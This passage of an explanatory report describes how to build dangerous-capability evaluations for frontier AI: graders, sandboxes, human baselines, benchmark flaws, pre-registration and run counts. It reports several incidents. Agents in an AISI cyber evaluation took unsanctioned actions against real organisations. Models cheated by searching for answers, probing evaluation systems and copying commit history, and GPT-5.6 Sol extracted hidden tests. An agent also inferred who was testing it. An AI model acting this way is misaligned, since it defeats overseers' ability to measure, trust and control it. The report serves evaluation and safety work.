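Questions can also leak through the developer. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, which makes OpenAI's scores on it harder to interpret. Even without such a deal, an evaluator who tests a model through the developer's systems sends the developer every question. The access agreement should specify whether the developer may store the questions or train on them. If another company's model does the grading, that company receives the rubrics and answers as well.

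Some questions could help an attacker. SecureBio left out a small amount of virology material that it judged too hazardous. This made the test safer to share, but it also made scores weaker evidence of a model's ability with the most dangerous methods. An evaluator that needs such questions should guard the rubrics even more closely than the questions, since a correct answer is usually more useful to an attacker. Running the grader on its own computers lets the evaluator avoid sending the questions or rubrics to another company.

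The evaluator should also divide the question set before storing it. The British institute takes example questions for its prompts from one part, tunes the prompts on a second and reports scores on a third. Without this split, the final score could partly reflect prompts tuned to the questions being scored.

### When the model arrives

Running the set is quick compared with building it. The institute typically collects five answers per question and averages the marks, because a model's answers to the same question vary. A set of 300 questions therefore produces 1,500 answers, which is far too many for experts to mark in a short time but manageable for an automatic grader.

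Evaluators should count refusals separately from wrong answers. Suppose a model answers 56 of 100 questions correctly, gets 14 wrong and refuses 30. Its score is 56% on all the questions but 80% on those it attempted. The 56% figure understates how many questions the model could answer if someone got past its refusals, while the 80% figure may overstate its accuracy because the refused questions could be harder. Evaluators should report both figures and, if the developer provides a helpful-only version, ask that version the refused questions.

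The grader also needs to be checked on the new model's answers, because good results on an older model's don't guarantee that it will mark these well. When a model is much more capable than earlier ones or comes from an unfamiliar family, the institute typically has experts mark 50 of its answers for each question set. At ten minutes an answer, that takes about eight hours per set, so the evaluator should book the experts before access begins. If the grader does badly, staff can improve its prompt and re-mark the stored answers without rerunning the model.

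A stronger model may also reveal errors in the questions or answer key that earlier models did not reveal. If it repeatedly gives the same answer and that answer differs from the key, a specialist should review the question again, preferably without knowing which answer came from the model.

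## Building agent environments and measuring human baselines

To build an agent environment, engineers write a task, set up an isolated computer system for it, give the model tools and write code that scores the outcome. Skilled people then attempt the same task so that evaluators know how hard it is. This work takes too long to fit into a review window. In 2024, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) said its first evaluation suites, which covered more than agent tasks, had taken "thousands of hours" of work.

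### Specifying the task

METR's HCAST is a collection of tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. Each task consists of instructions, starter resources such as code or data, and a scoring function. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 97 HCAST tasks, which take people between one minute and 30 hours. One task of about an hour is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples alone. An eight-hour task is to make a financial program run 30 times faster.

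The instructions are usually short, from a sentence or two to a few paragraphs. They still have to mention everything the scoring code will check, because a model can't satisfy a requirement they leave out.

Builders often make a family of similar tasks, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes. A model that solves one version will probably solve the others, so METR weights each task by 1 divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. Sixteen crossword tasks would together count as much as four unrelated tasks. An evaluator with a fixed budget therefore learns more from new families than from new versions.

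A long task also needs a map of its steps. In *CyScenarioBench*, the security company Irregular explains that it uses attack trees, which record what an attacker must have achieved before each step becomes possible. Builders can use the tree to award partial credit, but they shouldn't show it to the model. Open Philanthropy asks that a high score require the model to find and connect the steps without help.

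The choice of task limits what evaluators can conclude from the scores. A single mistake rarely ruins an attempt at one of METR's tasks, partly because tasks where it did would make human attempts more expensive. The tasks also involve no other agents, and little in the environment changes unless the model changes it. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on the messier tasks in the suite, so scores on tidy tasks probably overstate how well a model would do in a real company's network.

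### The sandbox and its tools

A sandbox isolates the computer on which the model's commands run. AISI's open-source evaluation framework, Inspect, keeps the model outside the sandbox. Inspect receives each command from the model, runs it in the sandbox and returns the result.

AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* divides isolation into three parts: which tools the model can use, whether it could break out onto the host machine, and which networks it can reach. The toolkit includes Docker Compose for simple set-ups, Kubernetes for larger ones, and Proxmox, which runs full virtual machines and gives the strongest isolation. Builders have to decide on all three for each task because a coding exercise and a test of hacking ability carry different risks.

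The network setting caused a serious incident at AISI in July 2026. In 10 of 122 runs of a cyber evaluation across seven models, an agent took unsanctioned action aimed at real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). AISI found no evidence that this caused harm. OpenAI and Anthropic had also recently reported incidents in which their agents went beyond what they were authorised to do.

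The agents at AISI didn't have to break out of the sandbox to reach the internet, because staff had deliberately given them access so they could download tools. Staff had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. The prompt explains only part of the behaviour, because some agents did the same when they had everything they needed. AISI's general security monitoring detected the unusual traffic, but nobody had built a monitor to watch the evaluation while it ran.

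Evaluators can check for each of these faults before a new model arrives:

- Install the tools inside the sandbox, block outside connections by default, and confirm from inside that they fail.
- Write the limits of the task into the prompt.
- Have someone solve the task by the intended route, starting from the exact prompt the model will receive.
- Stage a harmless breach to see whether the live monitor catches it and how quickly staff can stop the run.

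AISI has adopted tighter network controls, live monitoring and checks that tasks are solvable. In its 1 October update, AISI said some of the security work was still unfinished.

A sandbox can also leak information to the agent inside it. In an experiment published in April 2026, AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. A model that can work this out can probably also tell that it is being tested, and may behave differently. Builders can check user names, network addresses and old log files for the same clues.

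Existing models can help find weaknesses. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how engineers used models to look for configuration errors in AISI's own cloud platform. Repeating such a search before each major test makes sense, though a stronger model may find a weakness that earlier ones missed.

### Scoring code and reference solutions

Scoring code checks the result of the agent's work, for example by running its program on data it hasn't seen. METR scores every HCAST task automatically, from 0 to 1. Many tasks allow only a score of 0 or 1, and for the others METR sets the minimum score that counts as success.

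RE-Bench, METR's set of seven machine-learning research tasks, bases its threshold for models on human results. In one task, people try to make a training script run faster without changing what it does. They have eight hours to get the best score they can. The threshold is the average score of those who spent seven to nine hours.

Before relying on the scoring code, the builder should run a reference solution through it. If a correct solution fails, either the code or the environment is broken. METR had a person complete every task in its original suite at least once. But one successful solution doesn't show that the code accepts other correct solutions. OpenAI audited two widely used coding benchmarks and found many tests that rejected correct solutions.

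SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. In each task, the model receives a description of a problem and changes the project's code, and automatic tests check the change. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had flawed tests that rejected working solutions. According to The Decoder, some tests required a particular way of writing the code, and others checked for functions that the task description never mentioned.

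The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI chose because models struggled with them. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If models failed all 82, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best reported score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so flawed tests may have accounted for much of the remaining gap to 100%. Models could still score higher than 84% by remembering the original fixes and so passing some of the flawed tests, and OpenAI found that several leading models could reproduce such fixes.

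OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation. The benchmark is larger and harder, with 731 public tasks in four programming languages, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* separately audited the whole set and judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The two audits used different definitions, so their figures don't necessarily conflict.

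Scoring code can also be too lenient. The best model score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*. If 30% of the tasks are broken, solving every sound task earns only 70%, so at least 10 points of the top score would have come from broken tasks, perhaps because the tests accepted incomplete solutions or the model had seen the answer.

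Overly strict tests, like wrong answer keys, make a model look safer than it is, while lenient tests can trigger unnecessary restrictions at release. A builder can catch overly strict tests by asking several engineers to solve the task from the description alone and checking that every correct solution passes. The builder can catch lenient tests by submitting solutions with deliberate mistakes and checking that they fail.

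METR found similar problems in its own suite. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it removed 15 of the 170 original tasks and changed the definitions of 40 others, about a third of the suite in total. The usual reasons were confusing descriptions, errors in the scoring code and easy ways to score without doing the task. A person had completed each of these tasks, so a check by a single solver isn't enough.

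### Scoring without doing the task

An agent that can change files and run programs may find a shortcut to a passing score. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked in its cyber evaluations sometimes tried to take such a shortcut. The share of runs with a detected attempt ranged from 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. These are minimum figures, because AISI's automated monitor may have missed some attempts.

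The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines outside the task and probed the evaluation software for the answer. In one case, AISI staff had accidentally made a task impossible, and the model kept looking for another way in. It ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation system. The attempt failed only because AISI had secured the system well.

Some shortcuts are much simpler. In SWE-bench Pro, some models copied solutions from the project's commit history, its record of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. A builder can prevent this by deleting the later history and searching the sandbox for other copies of the answer. Keeping the scoring code and answer outside the sandbox also helps, as does checking that an empty submission scores zero.

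Next, the builder can ask an engineer and an existing model to get a passing score by any means except doing the task. Each success reveals a shortcut to close, though a few may remain. For example, one RE-Bench task forbids certain programming methods, but models sometimes use them indirectly in a way that automatic checks can't detect. Someone still has to read transcripts, and the protocol needs a rule for scoring runs in which the model cheated.

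### Measuring how long people take

METR estimates the difficulty of most of its tasks by paying skilled people to do them. These baseliners have an average of about five years of relevant experience. They work in the same environment as the models, and METR records their screens and audio to prevent cheating. They earn bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others.

The original suite combined the 97 HCAST tasks and seven RE-Bench tasks with 66 tasks that each take a person 30 seconds or less. METR used more than 800 human attempts totalling 2,529 hours, which would take ten people working 40 hours a week more than six weeks. Almost all of that time went into 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, of which 286 succeeded. METR therefore needed nearly nine hours of work per successful attempt, counting the time spent on failed attempts.

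METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than the ordinary average does. If three people take 2, 4 and 8 hours, the geometric mean is 4 hours, while the ordinary average is about 4.7. METR then fits this formula to each model's results:

*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability and gives 50% at zero, so the model has a 50% chance of success when *t* equals *h*. We call *h* the model's 50% time horizon.

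Only the ratio of *h* to *t* affects the result, so errors in the human baselines change the model's reported time horizon. If every human time in the suite were twice as long as it should be, the time horizon would also be twice as long, even though the model's runs hadn't changed.

These errors can be large. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than a software project's maintainers to fix the same problems, because the contractors didn't know the code. The right comparison depends on the threat. A contractor resembles an outsider attacking an unfamiliar network, whereas a maintainer is closer to a malicious employee. Open Philanthropy often wants results from both professionals and novices, with enough time, training and tools for each.

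Counting only successful attempts introduces another bias. Slower people are more likely to run out of time or give up, so the remaining times are too short. Kwa and colleagues think this affects long tasks most, since fewer than half of the attempts on many of them succeed. METR's payment scheme made the bias worse by encouraging people to guess or give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. A small pilot would let an evaluator find such problems before paying for hundreds of hours of work.

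Reading time also distorts the results for short tasks. METR staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that people spent 25% to 75% of their time on 5-to-15-minute tasks reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

Human baselines should start only after the environment is stable, because the measured times may no longer apply if builders later change the task. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR changed both the definition and the human time of 13 tasks.

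### Why long tasks rarely have measured times

METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more in Time Horizon 1.1, up from 14, but it had measured human times for only five and relied on estimates for the other 26. AISI's cyber suite has the same weakness. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* says the suite has 95 tasks, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports timing people on just over a third of its tasks. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has few human times for those.

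Cost is probably a large part of the reason. If a task takes *t* hours, each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, and the evaluator wants *n* successful times, then

expected hours = *n* × *t* ÷ *s*

This assumes that failed attempts take as long as successful ones. Longer tasks increase *t* and usually reduce *s*, so the cost grows faster than task length. The table assumes three successful attempts per task and a wage of $100 an hour, and its success rates are invented.

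| Length of task | Success rate | Expected hours of work | Cost in wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80% | 4 | $375 |
| 4 hours | 60% | 20 | $2,000 |
| 8 hours | 45% | 53 | $5,300 |
| 20 hours | 30% | 200 | $20,000 |

The 20-hour task costs 53 times as much as the one-hour task. When people give up early, the evaluator pays less but also learns less about how long the task takes.

At these rates, measuring 26 eight-hour tasks would take about 1,390 hours, more than half the time METR spent on its entire original suite. The wages would come to about $139,000, which a well-funded evaluator could afford. Finding enough specialists is likely to be harder, because someone with a regular job can spare an hour for a test much more easily than three working days.

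An evaluator can save money by timing people on a few long tasks from different families and asking experts to estimate the times for the rest. Comparing estimated and measured times on tasks that have both shows how far off the experts tend to be. METR's results for recent models were still very uncertain. Its upper estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 2.3 times the central estimate, down from 4.4 times before METR added more long tasks.

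### "The Last Ones"

AISI built a cyber range (a test network) called "The Last Ones" to see whether a model can carry out a long attack on a company network. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database, which takes 32 steps on several machines. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that this would take a human 20 hours. The range therefore has the same weakness as most of METR's long tasks, whose human times are also estimates.

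The agent uses Kali Linux, an operating system that includes security-testing tools. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), AISI groups the 32 steps into nine milestones and allows up to 100 million tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write) per attempt.

In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. If AISI had scored only complete attacks, every earlier model would have scored zero.

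AISI later tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. The increase alone is weak evidence of improvement. If both versions had a 45% chance of finishing each attempt, their totals would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. The earlier checkpoint never finished AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", while the newer one finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, which makes a real improvement more likely.

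"Cooling Tower" also shows a problem with long chains of steps. AISI built it to test attacks on industrial equipment, but the first checkpoint got stuck in the ordinary office systems that came before, so evaluators learned little about its ability to attack the equipment itself. A builder can avoid this by saving a copy of the range at each milestone, so that evaluators can also start the model partway through.

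Because the ranges already existed, AISI could test the newer checkpoint without building anything. But neither range has human defenders or penalises a model for actions that would set off an alarm, so finishing one shows only that a model can attack a small, poorly defended network once it is inside.

AISI plans to add defenders. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) warns that ranges with active defenders are much more complex and expensive to build, and that results depend on the defenders' skill. If the defenders are people, evaluators also have to book them for every run, which moves some of the work back into the review window.

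### Packaging the environment for a new model

If an environment works with only one model's software, engineers have to rewrite part of it for each release. Inspect separates the task from the model, so evaluators can run the same task on a new model by changing the connection. Its companion library has more than 200 ready-made evaluations. According to AISI, Apollo Research dropped its own framework after a three-month trial of Inspect because Inspect offered features that would have taken Apollo months to build.

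A framework is only part of the infrastructure. AISI's engineering guide also covers isolation, connections to developers' models, researchers' working systems, and the computing power to host large models. AISI spent two years building these systems. A new evaluator can reuse some of the code but still needs staff who can operate and secure it.

Moving existing tests to another framework can change the scores. METR switched from its own framework, Vivaria, to Inspect for Time Horizon 1.1 and compared five models on the old tasks under both frameworks. The estimated time horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and from 94 to 78 for o3, but rose from 122 to 164 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of this was random variation, but METR found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria.

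An evaluator should therefore change frameworks well before a new model arrives and rerun older models to measure the effect. Older models may be impossible to rerun later. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 earlier models, partly because developers had withdrawn some and others would have needed major changes to work with the new tools.

A full trial run on an older model is also worthwhile. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that about 1,000 runs take a day in theory, but staff often have to restart some because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing.

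### How much AI can build

AI models can now do part of the construction, so evaluators might be able to wait and build more of their tests after the new model arrives. Anthropic has released two open-source tools for this. In Petri, one model plays the users and tools in an invented scenario, and another scores how the tested model behaves. Bloom takes a description of a behaviour and generates scenarios to measure how often it occurs.

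Both tools are suited to testing what a model tends to do, such as whether it deceives a user. An evaluator who notices something odd during the review window could use them to write a follow-up test quickly. They are much less suited to testing dangerous abilities. A model that simulates a computer network may report that an attack worked when a real network would have blocked it, so the evaluator still needs real software and a sandbox. AI tools also cannot supply human baselines.

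Models can write ordinary environment code, including setup scripts and scoring functions, but someone still has to find the mistakes. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro gives some idea of how well AI can find them. The audit used AI agents that could inspect files and run tests, and five experienced engineers reviewed each task the process flagged. According to NeuronFeed, the engineers identified overly lenient tests in 9.4% of tasks and the agents in 4.1%. If the engineers were right, the agents missed more than half of the tasks with such tests.

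AISI had a better experience with a narrower task, detecting cheating. Its automated monitor helped staff search far more transcripts than they could have read, though they revised it several times and tested it against examples they had found by hand.

Building environments faster could make checking them harder. Suppose AI agents produce 100 environments in a week and 30 are broken, about the share OpenAI found in SWE-bench Pro. If an engineer needs eight hours to review each environment, the evaluator needs 800 hours of review before it can trust the set. That would take five engineers four weeks, which would fill a 20-business-day window and leave them no time to run the tests.

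## Fixing the protocol before results are seen

While engineers build the tests, the evaluator can decide how to run them and what the results will mean. Pre-registration means writing a dated protocol that sets out the hypotheses, methods, scoring and decision rules before seeing any results. Researchers usually file the protocol on a website that records when it was submitted. They then follow it as closely as they can and report any departures.

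According to *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023), medical researchers set up the first registries in the 1960s to help recruit trial participants. The 2013 version of the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki requires researchers to register every clinical study in a public database before recruiting the first participant, which makes it harder to hide a trial with an unwelcome result. Pre-registration in its fuller sense began in 1974, when a parapsychology journal introduced it to make experiments more rigorous.

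Psychologists began fixing their protocols before seeing results after many published findings turned out to be unreliable. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) explains that a significance test assumes a single analysis. A researcher who tries 20 independent analyses, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" effect where none exists. Repeating analyses until one is significant is called p-hacking. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah recount in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) that investigators found Cornell University's Food and Brand Lab had often re-analysed data until effects appeared, and that 18 retractions followed.

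### What it guards against

Unlike a psychologist, who usually hopes to find an effect, a developer waiting to release a model usually hopes to find nothing dangerous. Freedom to adjust the analysis after seeing the results can therefore make the model seem safer than it is.

A developer that hasn't fixed its threshold in advance can move it after seeing the results. If it has been treating 60% as the danger level and the model scores 63%, staff may find reasons why 60% was too strict. Those reasons may be good, but nobody can tell whether staff would have looked for them if the model had scored 57%.

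A team that is happy with a low score has little reason to keep trying, so it may stop elicitation early. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a certain kind of software flaw. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts. Fixing the elicitation budget in advance keeps the amount of effort from depending on the score, though it doesn't guarantee that anyone will find the better scaffold.

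Evaluators can also choose among ways of scoring, and the choice can determine whether a new model looks more capable than its predecessor. OpenAI's report on o3 used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test with one correct option per question, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. SecureBio later ran the harder version it recommends, in which the model must pick out every correct option, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, note that SecureBio published its recommendation after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI couldn't have followed it.

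### How rarely developers commit in advance

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities. It has 28 criteria, refined with feedback from 23 outside experts. One criterion is whether a developer states the scores that would indicate a dangerous ability or its absence, and whether it set them before testing. Another covers what results would have changed the developer's conclusion, and whether the developer registered that interpretation publicly or with a credible third party.

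Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. None of the reports gave concrete conditions that would have overturned its conclusions. These were among the most detailed reports of their time, so other developers probably did no better. But the reports came out before STREAM existed, and three reports from one season are weak evidence about what developers do now.

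Companies' safety frameworks are the natural place to set thresholds in advance, but most are vague. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), xAI's framework was then the only one to name the benchmarks it would use, but xAI had not decided which scores would trigger a response. Anthropic had not yet specified which abilities would put a model at its fourth safety level.

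*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe", and companies often said only that they "may consider" a step such as pausing. Some had weakened their commitments without publishing a record of the changes.

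This vagueness could soon have legal consequences, because California's SB-53 allows a company to be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. It is hard to prove that a company broke a promise to consider something, and Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what would count as a violation.

Thomas and colleagues provide a rare public example of a protocol written for a model that didn't exist yet. They studied research in which a language model labels data, for example by deciding whether a person or an AI wrote a peer review. They first tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on existing models. On 25 March 2026, they registered their methods and committed to repeating them on the first eligible model released afterwards. xAI released that model, Grok 4.20, six days later.

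The study tested whether prompts that produced a false finding on one model would do so on the next. Counting the two tasks separately, seven prompts had produced false findings on the previous model, and only one did so again. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the share that failed to carry over runs from 49% to 97%. Some of the false findings may also have been due to chance, since in one task a model guessing at random would have met the threshold for a false finding about 31% of the time.

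The study didn't test for dangerous abilities, but evaluators can borrow its main safeguard, which is that people can't tune an analysis to a model they can't yet run. This works for outside evaluators who register their protocol before they get access. A developer can test checkpoints for months, so it should fix its protocol before the first of those tests.

### What to write down

The table shows a protocol for an invented test in which a model attacks a mock company network.

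| Decision | Example of a rule |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model can take over a small, undefended network without human help |
| Score that triggers action | A success rate above 30% puts the model in the higher risk tier |
| Elicitation budget | Two engineers work for five days and try at least three scaffolds on separate practice tasks |
| Number of runs | 42, with up to 100 million tokens each |
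| Refusals | Use the helpful-only version; if it still refuses in more than 10% of runs, the result cannot count as below the threshold |
| Cheating | Two reviewers read the transcript; confirmed cases count as failures, and the report also gives the score with them dropped and with them counted as successes |
| Exclusions | Drop a run only if logs show that the infrastructure failed, and replace it |
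| Ambiguous results | Treat the model as above the threshold unless one further batch of 42 runs settles the question |
| Amendments | Date and explain every change, and state who had seen results from the new model |

A low score supports the claim only under certain assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that developers should have to list and defend these assumptions, and halt development if they can't. One such assumption is that a model would need to succeed at the test task to do the dangerous one. But a model that can't take over the mock network alone might still be very useful to a human attacker.

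High and low scores can also differ in how much they prove. In a hypothetical example, McCaslin and colleagues treat a multiple-choice score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, as strong evidence against expert ability. A higher score only leads to further testing, because answering the questions is much easier than doing the laboratory work.

Exclusion rules should cover whole models as well as single runs. Thomas and colleagues retried each unusable answer once and dropped it if the retry also failed. They discarded a model's results if more than half of its answers were unusable. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash exceeded this limit for every prompt in one of their two tasks. Because they set the rule before seeing the results, readers have less reason to suspect that they removed the model because its answers were inconvenient.

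Changes to the protocol are acceptable if readers can see them. For instance, Thomas and colleagues disclosed that a model they had added to their earlier results was not on the registered list.

Publishing the whole protocol could reveal test questions or help a developer train its model to stay just under a threshold. The evaluator can instead deposit the protocol with a third party or publish a cryptographic hash of it, which is a short code calculated from the document. The hash does not reveal the contents, but if anyone edits the document, it will no longer match the published hash.

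### Cheating in METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) published three time-horizon estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, all from the same set of runs. The model had cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it used intermediate submissions to learn what the hidden tests contained.

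| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

If a model succeeds honestly in three runs, fails honestly in three and cheats in four, its success rate is 30% with the cheating runs counted as failures, 50% with them excluded and 70% with them counted as successes.

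Counting runs in which the model cheated as failures assumes that it couldn't have done the task honestly, which may be untrue. Dropping those runs assumes that it would have succeeded as often as in its other runs, which is too generous if it cheats mostly on tasks it can't do. Counting them as successes makes little sense for a test of software engineering, but it makes more sense if the threat is a model that breaks into systems, since stealing the answer from a protected file is a form of hacking.

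The choice also changes how the model compares with others. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the 11.3-hour estimate puts the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6. Either of the other estimates would put it far above the figure of at least 16 hours that METR had published for Claude Mythos Preview.

METR already had a standard rule that cheating counts as failure. This rule determined which of the three figures was the main result, so neither METR nor OpenAI could choose one after seeing them all. METR also reported the other two figures and said that none of the three was a robust measurement.

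The rule couldn't show what the model would have done if it had worked honestly. It also depended on catching the cheating, since a missed case counts as a success. METR adds that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. No scoring rule could fix the test's shortage of long tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks were meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, so an estimate of 71 or 270 hours goes well beyond what it can measure. In a January post on METR's website, a METR researcher had warned that many people overstate the precision of these estimates.

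METR still had to assess the risk. It judged from other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and from the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of the best existing ones and did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. That judgment may well be right, but METR's post doesn't give a time horizon that would have led to the opposite conclusion.

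A decision rule could have made the judgement easier to check. For example, a rule might require extra safeguards at a time horizon of 30 hours. Under METR's scoring, the central estimate of 11.3 hours is below that threshold, but the interval extends to 40 hours. The protocol therefore has to specify whether the central estimate or the upper end of the interval counts. It also has to specify what happens when different scorings fall on different sides of the threshold.

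The evaluator could, for example, close the loopholes and repeat the affected runs once, with the forbidden shortcuts listed in the prompt. If the scorings still disagree, the evaluator could treat the model as above the threshold. It would need to reserve time in the review window for the repeats.

### How many runs to request

A success rate from a few runs is very uncertain. The Wilson interval gives a reasonable range for the true rate even when there are few runs. If the model succeeds in a share *p* of *n* runs, the 95% interval is

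(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

AISI tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones". One succeeded in 3 of 10 runs, which gives an interval of about 11% to 60%. The other succeeded in 6 of 10, which gives an interval of about 31% to 83%, so the two intervals overlap widely.

Before testing, the evaluator can work out which results would settle the question. In the table, the model counts as below or above a 30% threshold only if its whole interval is on that side of 30%.

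| Runs | Successes that put the model below 30% | Ambiguous | Successes that put it above 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1 to 5 | 6 or more |
| 20 | 0 or 1 | 2 to 10 | 11 or more |
| 42 | 0 to 6 | 7 to 18 | 19 or more |
| 100 | 0 to 21 | 22 to 38 | 39 or more |

With 10 runs, a single success rules out a clear "below" result, and a model with a true success rate of 60% has only a 63% chance of a clear "above". With 42 runs, that chance rises to about 98%.

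Comparing two models takes more runs, because both rates are uncertain. If the true rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, with average *p̄*, the number of runs each model needs is

*n* = (1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)))² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (its power). Telling 30% from 60% takes about 42 runs for each model, but telling 30% from 40% takes about 356, which few evaluators could carry out for a long task.

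The evaluator can run the older model before the window opens, so only the new model's 42 runs have to wait. Extra runs of the older model reduce the number of runs the new model needs. If the older model's rate were known exactly, the new model would need only about 20.

The evaluator needs to agree with the developer on the number of simultaneous runs as well as the total number of tokens. At 100 million tokens each, 42 runs could use 4.2 billion tokens. If each run takes ten hours, running them one at a time would take 17.5 days without a break, more than half of a four-week window. Running ten at once would take about 50 hours.

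Repeating one task makes the estimate more precise only for that task. Another hundred attempts at the mock network would reveal little about a network with different defences.

### Agreements to sign early

Evaluators can negotiate most access terms before the model exists. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, a version it called "railfree", the model's unedited written reasoning, and a guide to running it with OpenAI's agent software. Evaluators can ask for each of these in advance, along with notice of any change to the model and extra time if access fails.

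Publication rights are harder to agree on. METR tested the model under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says both sides understood that the review was to check for confidential information, and that the review didn't change METR's conclusions. But this understanding was informal, and OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR says the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. It had evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under similar terms.

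It would be better to put the understanding in the contract. The contract could give the developer five working days to mark confidential details, with no right to change conclusions, and let the evaluator state that something was removed. An evaluator is in a stronger position to ask for this before the developer has a release date and an unwelcome result.

Human baselines and uplift trials may need approval from an ethics committee. The committee needs to see how the evaluator will recruit, pay and protect participants, so the evaluator must write that part of the protocol before applying. The evaluator should also ask the committee to approve the trial for a future model within stated limits, because a new application during the review window could use up most of it.

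STREAM is a useful checklist at this stage, although McCaslin and colleagues designed it for final reports. Before testing, an evaluator can fill in the threat, thresholds, question format, grading and human baseline on its three-page template, leaving blanks for the model version, the results and the time staff had to interpret them. For any details too dangerous to publish, STREAM accepts a statement from an independent body that has seen them. The agreement with that body is also best arranged early.

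A complete STREAM report can still describe a bad test, because the standard covers only how well developers report their evaluations. The first version also leaves out uplift trials and red-teaming.

### Leaving room for surprises

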